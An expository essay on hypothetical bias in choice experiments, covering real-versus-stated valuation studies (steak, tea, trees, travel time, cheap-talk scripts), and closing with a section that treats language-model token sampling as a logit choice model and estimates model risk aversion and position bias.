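Their data cannot support such a strong conclusion. The standard errors were 0.112 and 0.121, so if the two estimates are independent, as Carlsson and Martinsson assumed, the standard error of the difference is about 0.165. The 95% interval for the hypothetical value then runs from 45% too low to 70% too high. If students had overstated the value of a donation by 35%, the median bias that Murphy and colleagues found in amounts, this test would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The chance would have reached 80% only if the overstatement had been more than 80%.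 These figures are probably somewhat pessimistic, since the same students took part twice and a paired test would have been more sensitive.

The published coefficients also give a second ratio. The students valued sending a donation to the Baltic instead of the Mediterranean at about 27 kronor of their own money in the hypothetical part (0.885/0.033) and about 37 in the real part (0.923/0.025). This time the hypothetical value is lower. The uncertainty is again larger than the gap, so the difference is not evidence of bias, but it does show that a ratio estimated from 35 people is imprecise.

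Four questions were identical in both parts. The students changed 20 of their 140 answers to these questions, some towards more cash and some towards a larger donation, with no clear pattern. This looks more like noise than people becoming stingier when the money was real.

Practice may have mattered more than whether the money was real. Half the students answered a certain block of questions at the start of the hypothetical part, and the other half answered it at the end. Those who answered it first hardly responded to the amount of money offered, with a money coefficient of 0.007, indistinguishable from zero. For those who answered it last, the coefficient was 0.067. A test narrowly failed to reject stable preferences across the two orders (p = 0.065). In the real part, where everyone had already answered 16 practice questions, the order made little difference. *Do Hypothetical and Actual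 Marginal Willingness to Pay Differ in Choice Experiments?* (2001), which Carlsson and Martinsson published two years later, also mentions signs of learning. Comparing hypothetical answers given first with real answers given later therefore mixes the effect of real money with the effect of practice.

Boyle, Morrison and Taylor (2004), in *Why Value Estimates Generated Using Choice Modelling Exceed Contingent Valuation*, list further reasons not to generalize from this experiment: the subjects were students, the same people answered both parts, and each question had only two options. Because subjects could not decline both options, the experiment could not have detected a general tendency to accept something. Using the same people is a particular worry with donations, because *Self Image and Choice Experiments* reports that people valued contributions to wildlife campaigns less when they made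 real choices straight away than when they had answered hypothetical questions first. In Carlsson and Martinsson's experiment, answering the hypothetical questions first may have raised the values in the real choices, bringing them closer to the hypothetical ones.

*Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods* (Cameron and colleagues, 2002) partly answers this objection by using an independent sample for each format. Seven samples valued the same good, one through an actual purchase and six through different hypothetical formats. The analysis allowed the amount of noise to vary between formats. Alfnes and Steine count the study among those that could not reject equal marginal values.

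### Trips, prescriptions and markets

Researchers arranged all the real choices described so far. A few studies instead use choices people made outside any experiment, which are a harder but messier test of the survey.

The earliest of these experiments gave scale correction its reputation. *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992; published in 1994) compared the recreation sites people reported visiting with the same people's choices between hypothetical sites, which had attributes based on those of the real ones. Preferences seemed to differ when each kind of data was modelled separately. But according to Haghani and colleagues, this study and a later one by some of the same researchers showed that the two kinds of data could lead to similar conclusions once the analysis allowed for different scales.

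The real condition here was a past trip, with travel costs the visitor had actually paid. That is more realistic than a draw in a classroom, but the researcher has to rely on people's reports of where they went and guess what they knew about each site. To address the second problem, the later study, *Perceptions versus Objective Measures of Environmental Quality* (Adamowicz, Swait and colleagues, 1997), compared a model that described sites by objective measures with one that used respondents' beliefs about them. The model with beliefs did slightly better. Beliefs matter when comparing survey and field data because a survey tells respondents what each option is like. If visitors wrongly believe that a lake is clean, their real and hypothetical trade-offs can appear to differ even when their tastes are the same.

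Mark and Swait (2003), in *Using stated preference and revealed preference modeling to evaluate prescribing decisions*, made a similar comparison for doctors who treat alcoholism. They used real data on how often doctors prescribed existing medications and how they perceived those medications. For the hypothetical data, doctors decided whether to prescribe invented drugs that differed in efficacy, side effects, price and other attributes. In the joint model, the two sets of coefficients appeared to be "equal, up to scale". A companion paper, *Using Stated Preference Modeling to Forecast the Effect of Medication Attributes*, appears to describe the same survey, which covered 1,388 addiction specialists (a 65% response rate) and gave each doctor four choices between two invented drugs and no medication.

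This is a much larger group than 35 students, and prescriptions have real consequences, but mainly for the patient. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people treat their own money the same way in both settings. The real data also have a weakness, because a doctor who prescribes a drug often may come to think well of it. The perceptions would then partly result from the choices they are supposed to explain.

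The comparison also cannot cover every attribute. Mark and Swait recommend hypothetical data for attributes that do not vary in the real market or that always vary together, but nobody can check the trade-off ratios for those attributes against real choices. Agreement on efficacy and side effects gives some reason to trust the survey on an untried feature, but that is an extrapolation.

*Using Choice Experiments to Value Non-Market Goods and Services* (List, Sinha and Taylor, 2006) reports two field experiments. One was part of a real fundraising campaign for a public good that would be provided only if donations reached a set level. It tested whether people gave, so it has no bearing on trade-off ratios. The other took place in an actual marketplace and measured both the decision to buy and the value of each attribute. The attribute values showed no evidence of hypothetical bias.

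They also tested *cheap talk*, a script that tells respondents beforehand that people tend to overstate what they would pay. With the script, hypothetical choices gave believable estimates of how many people would buy. This fits the pooled evidence from nine studies that Murphy and colleagues could compare, in which the average ratio of hypothetical to real value was 5.42 without correction and 1.59 with a script, a budget reminder or a statistical adjustment.

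However, List and colleagues warn that the script might make people's choices less consistent with one another. If the inconsistency is only extra noise, scale correction can deal with it. But if respondents apply the script's warning to some answers and ignore it in others, they may no longer be choosing by a single set of trade-offs. A researcher who needs only ratios would then be risking sound ratios to correct a total she does not need.

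Hudson, Gallardo and Hanson, in *Hypothetical (Non)Bias in Choice Experiments*, came even closer to ordinary shopping. They persuaded a supermarket in Germantown, Tennessee, to sell freshwater prawns, a new product there, at prices the researchers set each week. Shoppers did not know about the experiment. At the same time, the researchers mailed a choice experiment to local households and received 523 usable replies. They found no hypothetical bias for prawns, and some for shrimp and lobster, depending on the statistical model.

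The study's benchmark is doubtful, though. It compared stated willingness to pay with the average price shoppers paid, but a shopper who buys prawns at $10 might have been willing to pay $15. The average also excludes shoppers who thought $10 was too much. The comparison concerns each product's total value, so the study adds little to the case for trade-off ratios, despite its realistic setting.

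### Are hypothetical choices noisier than real ones?

Haghani and colleagues find that researchers tend to agree that hypothetical and real data differ in scale, but not on which should be noisier. Bradley and Daly expected survey choices to be less random than real ones. The salmon data fit this expectation, and so do the students' coefficients for money and donations, which were both larger in the hypothetical part.

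A meta-analysis, *An addendum to: a meta-analysis of hypothetical bias in stated preference valuation* (Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi, 2014), seems to show the opposite. It used 71 comparisons from the 23 studies in Murphy and colleagues' collection that had usable measures of spread, plus two other studies. On average, the standard deviation of real values was only about two-thirds that of hypothetical values.

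But that average combines three different quantities. Stefani and colleagues also report them separately, along with how closely each one follows the ratio of real to hypothetical amounts:

| What varies | Comparisons | Mean ratio, real to hypothetical | Correlation with the ratio of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values across people | 42 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| The model's error term | 16 | 0.90 | −0.13 |
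| The estimate of average value | 13 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Values vary across people partly because people want different things. Suppose three shoppers would really pay $4, $6 and $8 for a steak, and each doubles the figure in a survey. Their answers are $8, $12 and $16, so the standard deviation doubles too. The ratio of real to hypothetical spread is 0.5, even though every shopper may be choosing with perfect consistency. The figure of 0.58 is therefore weak evidence about the scale parameter. It largely reflects the overstatement of amounts, as the correlation of 0.81 suggests.

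The spread of the estimate reflects statistical precision, so it depends on sample size as well as behaviour. Only the error term resembles the noise in a choice model, and there the difference is small. Its 16 ratios range from 0.45 to 1.85, and their mean of 0.90 is about one standard error below 1, the value for equal noise. The error term still differs somewhat from scale in a choice experiment. Most of these studies measured the error in money, so it also grows if people give price less weight. Where each person answers only one question, the error term includes differences between people that the model does not explain, whereas repeated choices can show how consistent each person is.

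The comparisons also use different benchmarks. Stefani and colleagues compared surveys mainly with experiments in which people paid. Experimenters control what people see in those experiments too, so Bradley and Daly's reason for expecting less noise in surveys applies mainly to comparisons with choices in the field. Hypothetical choices could easily be noisier than paid choices in a laboratory but less noisy than choices in a supermarket.

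Allowing for scale can change a study's conclusion. Boyle and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which real and hypothetical choices about funding a citizens' guide to groundwater quality differed significantly. Two years later, Haab, Huang and Whitehead reanalysed the data, allowed the amount of noise to differ between the real and hypothetical choices, and found that the two sets agreed. Their finding may well be right, but a free scale gives the model one more way to account for a difference, which makes agreement easier to reach.

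The close link between average values and their spread also casts doubt on the simplest account of hypothetical bias, in which every respondent adds the same amount. If the three shoppers each added $4, they would say $8, $10 and $12, and the spread would not change, but in the data it tends to grow with the overstatement. One possible explanation is that the pull towards buying is strong in some people and absent in others, which would widen the spread of totals without changing anyone's premiums or affecting trade-off ratios. Another is that people give price too little weight when they are not paying, in which case their premiums would grow along with their totals.

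## When hypothetical questions distort the ratios themselves

In the steak and salmon experiments, most of the error canceled out in the premiums. In other experiments, people overstated the value of one attribute. Subtraction doesn't remove that error, because only one of the two options has the attribute.

### Goods with a moral side

Liebe, Glenk and colleagues (2019), in *A Web Survey Application of Real Choice Experiments*, offered tea to 299 German tea drinkers online. Each participant made eight choices between two small packets of Darjeeling and "none of these". The packets cost between €0.49 and €1.19 and differed only in price and in whether the tea was organic, fair trade, both or neither. Everyone received €2 for taking part. One group kept all of it, whatever they chose. For each person in the other group, the researchers drew one choice at random, deducted the price of the chosen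 packet and posted the tea.

The hypothetical group would pay €0.45 extra for organic tea and €0.60 extra for fair trade, compared with €0.30 and €0.43 in the paying group. Both differences were significant. The Swait–Louviere test rejected equal tastes even after allowing for different scales, with a statistic of 24.2 against a threshold of 19.7. But that test also covered the constants for buying tea at all, so the separate tests on the two premiums are better evidence that the trade-offs themselves differed.

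About 17% of the paying group refused to give a postal address, so they could not receive any tea. Their premiums were €0.49 for organic and €0.79 for fair trade, even higher than in the hypothetical group. Yet they rated environmental protection and fair trade no more important in their shopping than the others did. Liebe and colleagues suspect that some of them chose without expecting their choices to have consequences. This is plausible, but the subgroup is small and its members selected themselves.

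Boyle and colleagues found a similar gap for trees. They asked students in Atlanta to choose between trees that a local charity would plant downtown for a contribution of $8 to $26. In their preliminary results, students who were not paying valued an oak at $6.18 more than a crepe myrtle, and a medium tree at $5.61 more than a small one. For students who paid, the figures were $3.88 and $3.84.

Part of this gap may come from scale. The model used the same tree coefficients for every group and let only the price coefficient and the constants differ. If paying students simply chose more consistently, all their coefficients should have been larger, but in this model the difference could appear only as a stronger response to price. The estimates would then understate how much these students valued the trees. Boyle and colleagues had not yet tested for this.

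The published version of this work, by Taylor, Morrison and Boyle (2010), also covered a private good. Haghani and colleagues report that it showed no significant bias in marginal values for the private good and a significantly larger bias for the trees. But *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) cites the same article as evidence that stated and revealed marginal values are similar. These conflicting readings weaken the tree experiment as evidence of a moral bias.

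A more direct test compares a moral good with an ordinary one. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2011), in *Self-Image and Valuation of Moral Goods*, did this with contributions to a World Wildlife Fund project and a restaurant voucher. When the choice was hypothetical, people overstated the marginal value of the contribution but not of the voucher. If people were careless about money in all hypothetical choices, they should have overstated both.

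#### The self-image account

Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter's explanation is that people enjoy thinking of themselves as good. Ticking the box for wildlife in a survey costs them nothing and gives them some of this enjoyment, even if no money ever reaches the animals. Choosing a restaurant voucher doesn't, so in a choice model the extra enjoyment raises the coefficient of the moral attribute, not the opt-in constant.

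Their earlier paper, *Self Image and Choice Experiments*, adds that people also want to be honest with themselves and consistent from one choice to the next. Someone who has just been generous with imaginary money may therefore stay fairly generous when the money becomes real. *Good girl* (Halvorsen, 2010) models a related motive, the wish to make a good impression on others.

The account also predicts that people value contributions less as the stakes rise, and the data in the earlier paper fit this prediction. A likely reason is that the cost of a generous choice grows with the stakes while the boost to self-image does not. The same reasoning casts doubt on experiments that carry out only one of a participant's choices, picked at random. If there are 16 choices, each generous one costs on average a sixteenth of the stated amount, but the participant can feel good about all 16. Johansson-Stenman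 and Svedsäter conclude that even real-money values for the wildlife project were higher inside the experiment than outside it. Comparing hypothetical answers with those of paying participants therefore probably understates the bias for moral goods.

A rival explanation is that the paying participants understated what the good was worth to them. Boyle and colleagues point out that a student who likes street trees can free-ride by letting other people pay for them. People are tempted to do this only when the money is real, so free-riding would widen the gap between hypothetical and real choices even if nobody cared about self-image. It also applies to wildlife but not to restaurant vouchers, so we cannot use the voucher experiment to separate the two explanations. But free-riding is mainly a reason to refuse every tree, and it explains less well why people who do contribute would pay a smaller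 premium for an oak when the money is real.

### Travel time

People often err in the other direction when the question is about their own time. Haghani and colleagues describe how Brownstone and co-authors (2003) compared survey answers with the behaviour of American drivers who could pay to avoid morning peak congestion. The drivers valued saved time substantially more than the survey answers implied. Nielsen (2004) largely replicated this result in a Danish road-pricing experiment.

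The American drivers made their choices in ordinary life, not in an experiment. But as with recreation sites, mistaken beliefs may explain part of the gap. Drivers who thought the toll road saved more time than it did would seem to value each minute more than they actually do.

Krčál and co-authors (2019) avoided this problem by running a laboratory experiment in which participants traded money against unexpected waiting time. The hypothetical and real versions were identical except that in the real one participants had to wait and the money was theirs. The value of time in the hypothetical version was 70% of its value in the real one. Misinformation about the options can't explain this difference, since both versions described them identically.

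Unlike the trade-off for tea, the one for time is between two unpleasant things, a delay and a payment, and a survey respondent experiences neither. Whether her value of time comes out too low or too high depends on which she discounts more. People may find it harder to imagine the tedium of a delay than the loss of a few dollars. This is a guess, but it would explain why survey values of time come out too low.

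The direction of the bias varies even within transport. Haghani and colleagues report that Li and co-authors (2018), who studied how Australians chose between modes of transport, found similar stated and revealed values of time for car travel but a significantly higher stated value for public transport. Peer and co-authors (2014) found that people overstated the cost of arriving early or late. If the errors for car travel and public transport differ, the survey's ratio between the value of a minute in a car and a minute on public transport is also wrong.

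Hultkrantz and Savsin (2017) tested a commonly advised remedy for the bias, which is to build hypothetical options around something the respondent has really experienced. This lowered the stated value of time, so it makes the error worse where that value is already too low.

### Orderly answers without a prior value

So far we have assumed that people have a true value and that hypothetical questions distort it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, gave reason to doubt this. They showed students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The answers had consequences, because a random procedure determined whether the students had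 to buy.

The digits should not have mattered, but students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard and about $26 for the trackball, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16 and about $9. Both groups still offered about twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

In another of their experiments, students named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Students first asked about 50 cents demanded more than those first asked about 10 cents. Both groups demanded more for longer noises, as people with a stable dislike of noise would.

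Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness" because the general level of the prices is arbitrary, but the prices are consistent with one another. This partly supports the use of ratios. Someone could have learned a good deal from either group's prices about whether a student would take a keyboard or two trackballs, even though the amounts depended on an accident.

But it does not support every ratio. The premium for a keyboard over a trackball rose from about $7 in the bottom fifth to nearly $30 in the top fifth. This premium is a trade-off against money, and the anchor changed it about as much as it changed the totals. Only comparisons between products stayed roughly the same. In the steak experiment, by contrast, the dollar premium was stable.

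The experiment also makes consistent answers weaker evidence that a preference existed before the question was asked. A researcher who had seen only the students with high numbers would have found sensible, orderly prices and no sign of a problem. Once a student has a first price in mind, she can set the others relative to it, and they will be consistent even if the first was arbitrary. Students valued the keyboard above the trackball whatever their digits were, which does suggest a prior preference. The researchers could learn this only by varying something irrelevant and seeing which answers changed.

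Real money did not prevent the anchoring. A survey and a real-payment experiment that start from the same price may therefore produce the same premium, even if neither group would have named it without that starting price.

### When people have reason to answer truthfully

Economists call a question *incentive compatible* if a respondent cannot do better than to answer it truthfully. A survey need not involve immediate payment to meet this standard. Vossler and colleagues consider a yes-or-no vote on a single public project and set out four conditions that together are sufficient. The voter cares about the outcome, the authorities can make voters pay, the vote concerns only that project, and a yes vote sometimes raises the chance of the project and never lowers it. The effect of switching from no to yes on the voter's expected utility is then

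(increase in the chance of the project) × (utility with the project − utility without it)

The first factor is never negative, so a yes vote can help her only if she prefers the project to no project, and can only hurt her if she prefers no project. This holds whatever others do.

When a survey includes several votes, Vossler and colleagues add that the authorities must carry out at most one project, each vote must affect only one project, and the projects in the survey must match the ones the authorities might carry out. Otherwise a voter might reject a good project to improve the odds of a better one. Boyle and colleagues explain that a choice among three options creates a similar temptation, because someone whose favourite has no chance may vote for her second choice to keep out the third. The random draw used for steak and salmon avoids this problem because nobody else's choice affects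 what a participant gets.

Strategic answers can distort ratios as well as totals. For example, a respondent who wants more wildlife and thinks officials will read the results may exaggerate how much she cares about wildlife but not about soil erosion. Colombo, Budziński and colleagues (2022), in *The relative performance of ex-ante and ex-post measures*, note that a fully hypothetical survey rules out strategic answers and a fully consequential one rules out hypothetical bias. Most surveys fall in between, so they may suffer from both.

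#### An experiment with rows of trees

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory on 220 people in Quebec City. Each participant cast 12 votes for or against planting rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. Three groups knew they might really have to pay, and the researchers did carry out three of the projects. The fourth group paid nothing but learned that a government agency would see the results.

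The three paying groups did not differ significantly, even though one was not told how the votes would decide the outcome. The table compares the hypothetical group with the paying group that had the clearest rule.

| Value of | Paying, C$ | Hypothetical, C$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres more length | 3.90 | 6.30 | 1.6 |
| One more row | 12.48 | 17.63 | 1.4 |
| A stream-side location | 9.75 | 15.93 | 1.6 |
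| A mid-sized project in total | 45.05 | 59.63 | 1.3 |

This is almost the reverse of the steak result, since the marginal values were further off than the total. The hypothetical group was no keener on planting trees as such, and its constant was lower, though not significantly. The difference between the groups was clearly significant for length, borderline for rows and not significant for location. The analysis let the amount of noise differ between groups, so scale does not explain the gap.

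After the votes, participants said how much they thought the authorities would consider their choices. In the hypothetical group, those who expected more influence gave lower values. The fitted value of 100 metres fell from C$9.70 among people who expected "very weak" influence to C$5.50 among those who expected "moderate" influence. When Vossler and colleagues excluded everyone who expected weak influence or less, the hypothetical values no longer differed significantly from the real ones.

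They conclude that whether people expect consequences matters far more than whether the payment is real. The evidence for this is thin. Only 30 of the 55 people in the hypothetical group remained in the restricted comparison, so the test could easily have missed a difference. Participants also weren't randomly assigned to their beliefs. Other studies mostly point the other way. Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing the face validity of choice experiments* that people who expect more consequences usually state higher values, which they call "somewhat paradoxical". Perhaps the people who most want a policy are also the most willing to believe that their answers will help bring it about.

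Incentives do not guarantee good choices either. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by Luchini and Watson (2014), who set the cash value of each option and so knew which one was best for each participant. Participants often failed to pick the best option, and paying them according to their choices did not help.

### What honesty scripts achieve

Most surveys cannot offer real consequences, so many researchers ask respondents to be honest instead. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 172 articles that printed the cheap-talk script they had used. The original script, from 1999, had three parts: it described hypothetical bias, discussed why it occurs, and explained the consequences before asking respondents to answer as if the situation were real. Only 10% of the later scripts contained all three parts, and most were between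 51 and 200 words long. Studies of "cheap talk" have therefore tested quite different treatments.

Twelve of the articles also tested whether the script worked. It did in three, and the results were mixed in four. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues conclude that methods for reducing the bias are effective overall, with some variation. They distinguish studies that compare a script with real choices from those that only compare one hypothetical survey with another. In the second kind, a script usually counts as successful if it lowers the stated values.

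Colombo and colleagues surveyed people in southern Spain about olive farming and its effects on the environment and local jobs. Two scripts, used separately or together, did not significantly change the values, but letting respondents revise choices that contradicted their later answers lowered them. The study had no comparison group that actually paid, so the researchers had to assume that lower values were closer to the truth, and they say so explicitly. This assumption is reasonable for a public good, but the travel-time experiments show that it would be a poor general rule.

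An online food-choice experiment from 2026 compared respondents' stated values with those of people who actually paid. With a conventional script, stated values were still 46 to 52% higher. With a script written by an AI system, they came close to the values of people who paid. The result is promising, but one experiment can't show whether such scripts would work for other goods, or whether the improvement came from the script's wording or its length.

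A uniform reduction in values would affect trade-off ratios less than an uneven one, and scripts often work unevenly. Xhakollari and colleagues report that Carlsson and co-authors (2005) found lower values for every attribute of chicken but only some attributes of beef. In Moser and co-authors' (2013) experiment with apples, which included real payments, the script made a significant difference for only one attribute. Tonsor and Shupp (2011) found that a script worked better for attributes respondents didn't know well. Such a script might repair the ratios if the original bias was larger for unfamiliar attributes, but it would damage them if every attribute was equally biased.

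### Attribute-specific bias

Suppose that answering hypothetically multiplies the weight a person gives to each attribute by some factor k, which may differ between attributes. For time and money,

stated value of time = real value of time × (k for time / k for money)

If every k is the same, it acts like a change in scale and cancels out of the ratios. If the factors differ, the result is *attribute-specific bias*, which scale correction cannot remove because no single number corrects all the coefficients. In Krčál and co-authors' experiment, the ratio of the two factors was 0.7. People may have given waiting too little weight, or money too much, but we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

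In many of the failures, the distorted attribute may be money. In the tree-row experiment, participants who actually paid would give up about 320 metres of length for an extra row, and those answering hypothetically would give up about 280. Both groups valued a stream-side location at about 250 metres of length. These trade-offs barely differed between the groups, even though the hypothetical money values were 40 to 60% too high. Likewise, organic certification was worth 0.70 times as much as fair-trade certification to people who paid for their tea, and 0.75 times as much to people who didn't. These comparisons are imprecise, however. If we treat the tree estimates as independent, the hypothetical trade-off between rows and length could be anywhere from about 45% lower than the real one to 35% higher.

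How researchers design the price attribute can also distort its weight. Glenk and colleagues drew a random sample of choice experiments in agricultural and environmental economics and compared the estimated value of the best possible option with a threshold based on the highest price respondents had seen. The estimate exceeded the threshold in 65% of 304 cases. The choice of prices was an important factor in this, and some respondents seem to ignore price altogether, which also distorts trade-offs against money.

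But leaving out money doesn't guarantee sound ratios. Haghani and colleagues describe a study in which Aoki and co-authors (2010) told consumers about the taste and health risks of food products with and without additives. Information about taste had more effect on people who had to buy and eat the food, and information about health risks had more effect on people answering hypothetically. A survey would therefore overstate how much taste these consumers were willing to sacrifice for safety. The tea and tree-row experiments could not have revealed this kind of error between moral and ordinary attributes, because every attribute in them except price had a moral side.

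Researchers can't detect attribute-specific bias from one set of hypothetical answers. A respondent who gives price half its proper weight answers just as consistently as one who cares half as much about money, and the choice model fits both equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher needs real choices to compare with the hypothetical ones, or an experiment that varies something irrelevant, as Ariely and colleagues did with the digits. The same would be true of an AI system whose training had given one attribute too much weight in its answers.

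## Where scale comes from in a language model

A researcher can often set part of a language model's scale, and for some models she can read the numbers that produce each choice. With human respondents, she can only infer scale by comparing one set of choices with another.

### From scores to choices

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides these scores by the temperature, exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then draws the next token with these probabilities. If the prompt asks for a one-letter answer, A or B, that single draw determines the model's choice.

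*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this procedure is the logit choice model. The probability of each token follows the formula for the steak shopper, with the token's score in place of V and 1/T in place of the scale parameter, where T is the temperature. Drawing a token from these probabilities is equivalent to adding extreme value noise to every score and picking the token with the highest total. The size of the noise is proportional to the temperature. This noise distribution is exact for a language model because the software generates the noise, whereas for human choices it is a convenient assumption.

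Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises this to 84%, and doubling it lowers it to 60%. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports the same pattern when a language model stood in for human shoppers buying nappies. At temperatures below 1, the leading brand's market share was too large, and at temperatures above 1 the shares evened out. The temperature divides every score by the same number, so it cancels out of a trade-off ratio.

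Researchers can read the scores directly only in *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the internal parameters. For closed models, they usually have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The one-letter format matters in both cases. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) points out that a three-letter airport code can take several tokens, so no single score covers it.

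### The multiplier from utility to score

The temperature is only part of the scale. To get from scores to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that

score = κ × utility + a constant shared by every option in the question

The shared constant cancels when we compare two options, so only the difference between their scores matters. The multiplier κ (kappa) converts units of utility into units of score, and choices depend on κ/T. The researcher knows T but has to estimate κ.

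Buchanan and Foster assume that the multiplier κ is the same for all the questions they put to one model, but it need not be equal across models. A score gap of 4 in one model and 2 in another could mean that the first has a stronger preference, or that both have the same preference and κ is twice as large in the first.

Buchanan and Foster show that a developer can set κ separately from preferences. They further trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), a small open-weight model, towards the same, almost neutral attitude to risk, but with target multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. They then measured multipliers of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991.

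Ordinary training also changes the size of score gaps. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemma 4 (31B) on school mathematics problems. The base version spread its probability over several possible first tokens, and it answered correctly less often when the researchers forced it to start with a less likely one. The version trained to follow instructions put nearly all its probability on one first token, even though starting with a different one hardly changed its accuracy. A large score gap in a trained model may therefore reflect little difference in how good the options are.

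### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked seven open-weight and five closed models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with returns from 2 to 18% and standard deviations from 10 to 55%. The researchers read the open models' scores on 680 pairs. They gave the closed models 400 pairs and asked each question 20 times at a temperature of 1. Every pair also appeared with the portfolios in the opposite order.

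They modelled the utility of a portfolio as

utility = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

The parameter β measures risk aversion as the number of percentage points of expected return that a model gives up to lower the bracketed term by one. In the score gap between two portfolios, the coefficient on return is κ and the coefficient on the bracketed term is −κβ. Dividing the second coefficient by the first removes κ and leaves −β, as dividing by the price coefficient removed the scale for steaks.

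Suppose a model chooses between a safe portfolio (5% return, 10% standard deviation) and a risky one (12% and 20%). With the estimated parameters, and ignoring any position bias, Gemma 4 has a score gap of 7.6 in favour of the risky portfolio and would pick it more than 99.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 (8B) has a gap of 0.12 and would pick it 53% of the time. The first gap is about 60 times the second, but nearly all of this difference is due to the multiplier κ, which is 1.48 for Gemma and 0.039 for Llama. Divided by κ, the gaps are equivalent to 5.1 and 3.2 percentage points of return.

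#### Six consistency tests

Before estimating β, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices were consistent enough for a utility to make sense. The models did very well on three tests that concern the order of preference:

- When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability every time.
- When a model preferred portfolio 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, it nearly always preferred 1 to 3. Eleven models did so in at least 95% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 86%.
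- When the researchers gradually improved a portfolio from worse than a reference portfolio to better, preferences passed through indifference as they should.

A fourth test checked whether the models put their probability on the letters offered as answers. Most did, but Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

The other two tests concern the strength of preference, and the models did much worse on them. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one position. When the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both others, the odds between the original two changed. The logit formula rules this out within a single question, because the odds between two options depend only on their own scores. But adding an option changes the prompt, which can change every score.

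The index for this last test equals 1 when the odds do not change. Gemma 4 had the worst average (0.12) and Llama 3.1 (8B) the best (0.92). This comparison also needs a scale correction, because the index measures changes in score units. Taken at face value, the averages correspond to shifts in the score gap of about 2.7 for Gemma and 0.16 for Llama. Dividing these by each model's κ gives 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points of return, so the inferior option may have disturbed Llama's preferences more than Gemma's.

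#### Risk aversion and its stability

All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Qwen would need about 1.6 extra percentage points of return, and Ministral about 8.4, to move from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation to one with a 30% standard deviation.

Buchanan and Foster also repeated the estimates for the open models with randomly selected portfolio pairs, and with two other wordings of the original questions. The table shows β multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

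| Model | κ, main pairs | κ, random pairs | β, main pairs | β, random pairs | β, other two wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.63 | 0.87 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 and 2.1 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 and 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 2.03 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 and 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 and 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.5 and 5.1 |
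| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.041 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.2 and 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 and 3.2 |

With different pairs, the scale κ rose by 7 to 47%, but the ratio β never changed by more than 12%. So κ is not quite constant even within a model. The main pairs were chosen to differ widely in return and risk, and scores probably rise less than proportionally when the difference in utility is large.

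Rewording the question, however, changed the weight on risk relative to the weight on return, which scale correction can't repair. Ministral's β fell by more than half, and with one wording Llama 3.1 (8B) was almost neutral towards risk. Ministral was the most risk-averse of the seven models with the original wording, but Gemma 2 was more risk-averse than Ministral with both rewordings.

The method seems sound. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.00456 on portfolio pairs not used in training. The instability therefore probably comes from the models' dispositions rather than the estimator.

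### Position bias as a constant

Many models favour an option because of where it appears. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, asking them to pick the better summary with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. The test measured judgement rather than preference, but the forced choice works the same way.

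In a choice model, a pull towards the first position resembles the opt-in constant. It adds the same amount to the score of whatever comes first. The gap between the first and second options is then

original order: preference + position bias

swapped order: −preference + position bias

Half the difference between these two gaps is the preference, and half their sum is the bias. Researchers who can't read the scores can estimate the bias as a constant in the choice model. *DIAL* (2026) does this separately for each language model and shows that the order has to vary independently of the options. If the room with a harbour view always came first, researchers couldn't tell whether the model preferred the view or the first position.

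*GYROval* (2026) recounts a disagreement among researchers about whether models are drawn to option "A" because of its position or because of its letter. Swapping the contents of "A, listed first" and "B, listed second" removes both effects together, so measuring the preference doesn't require settling the disagreement.

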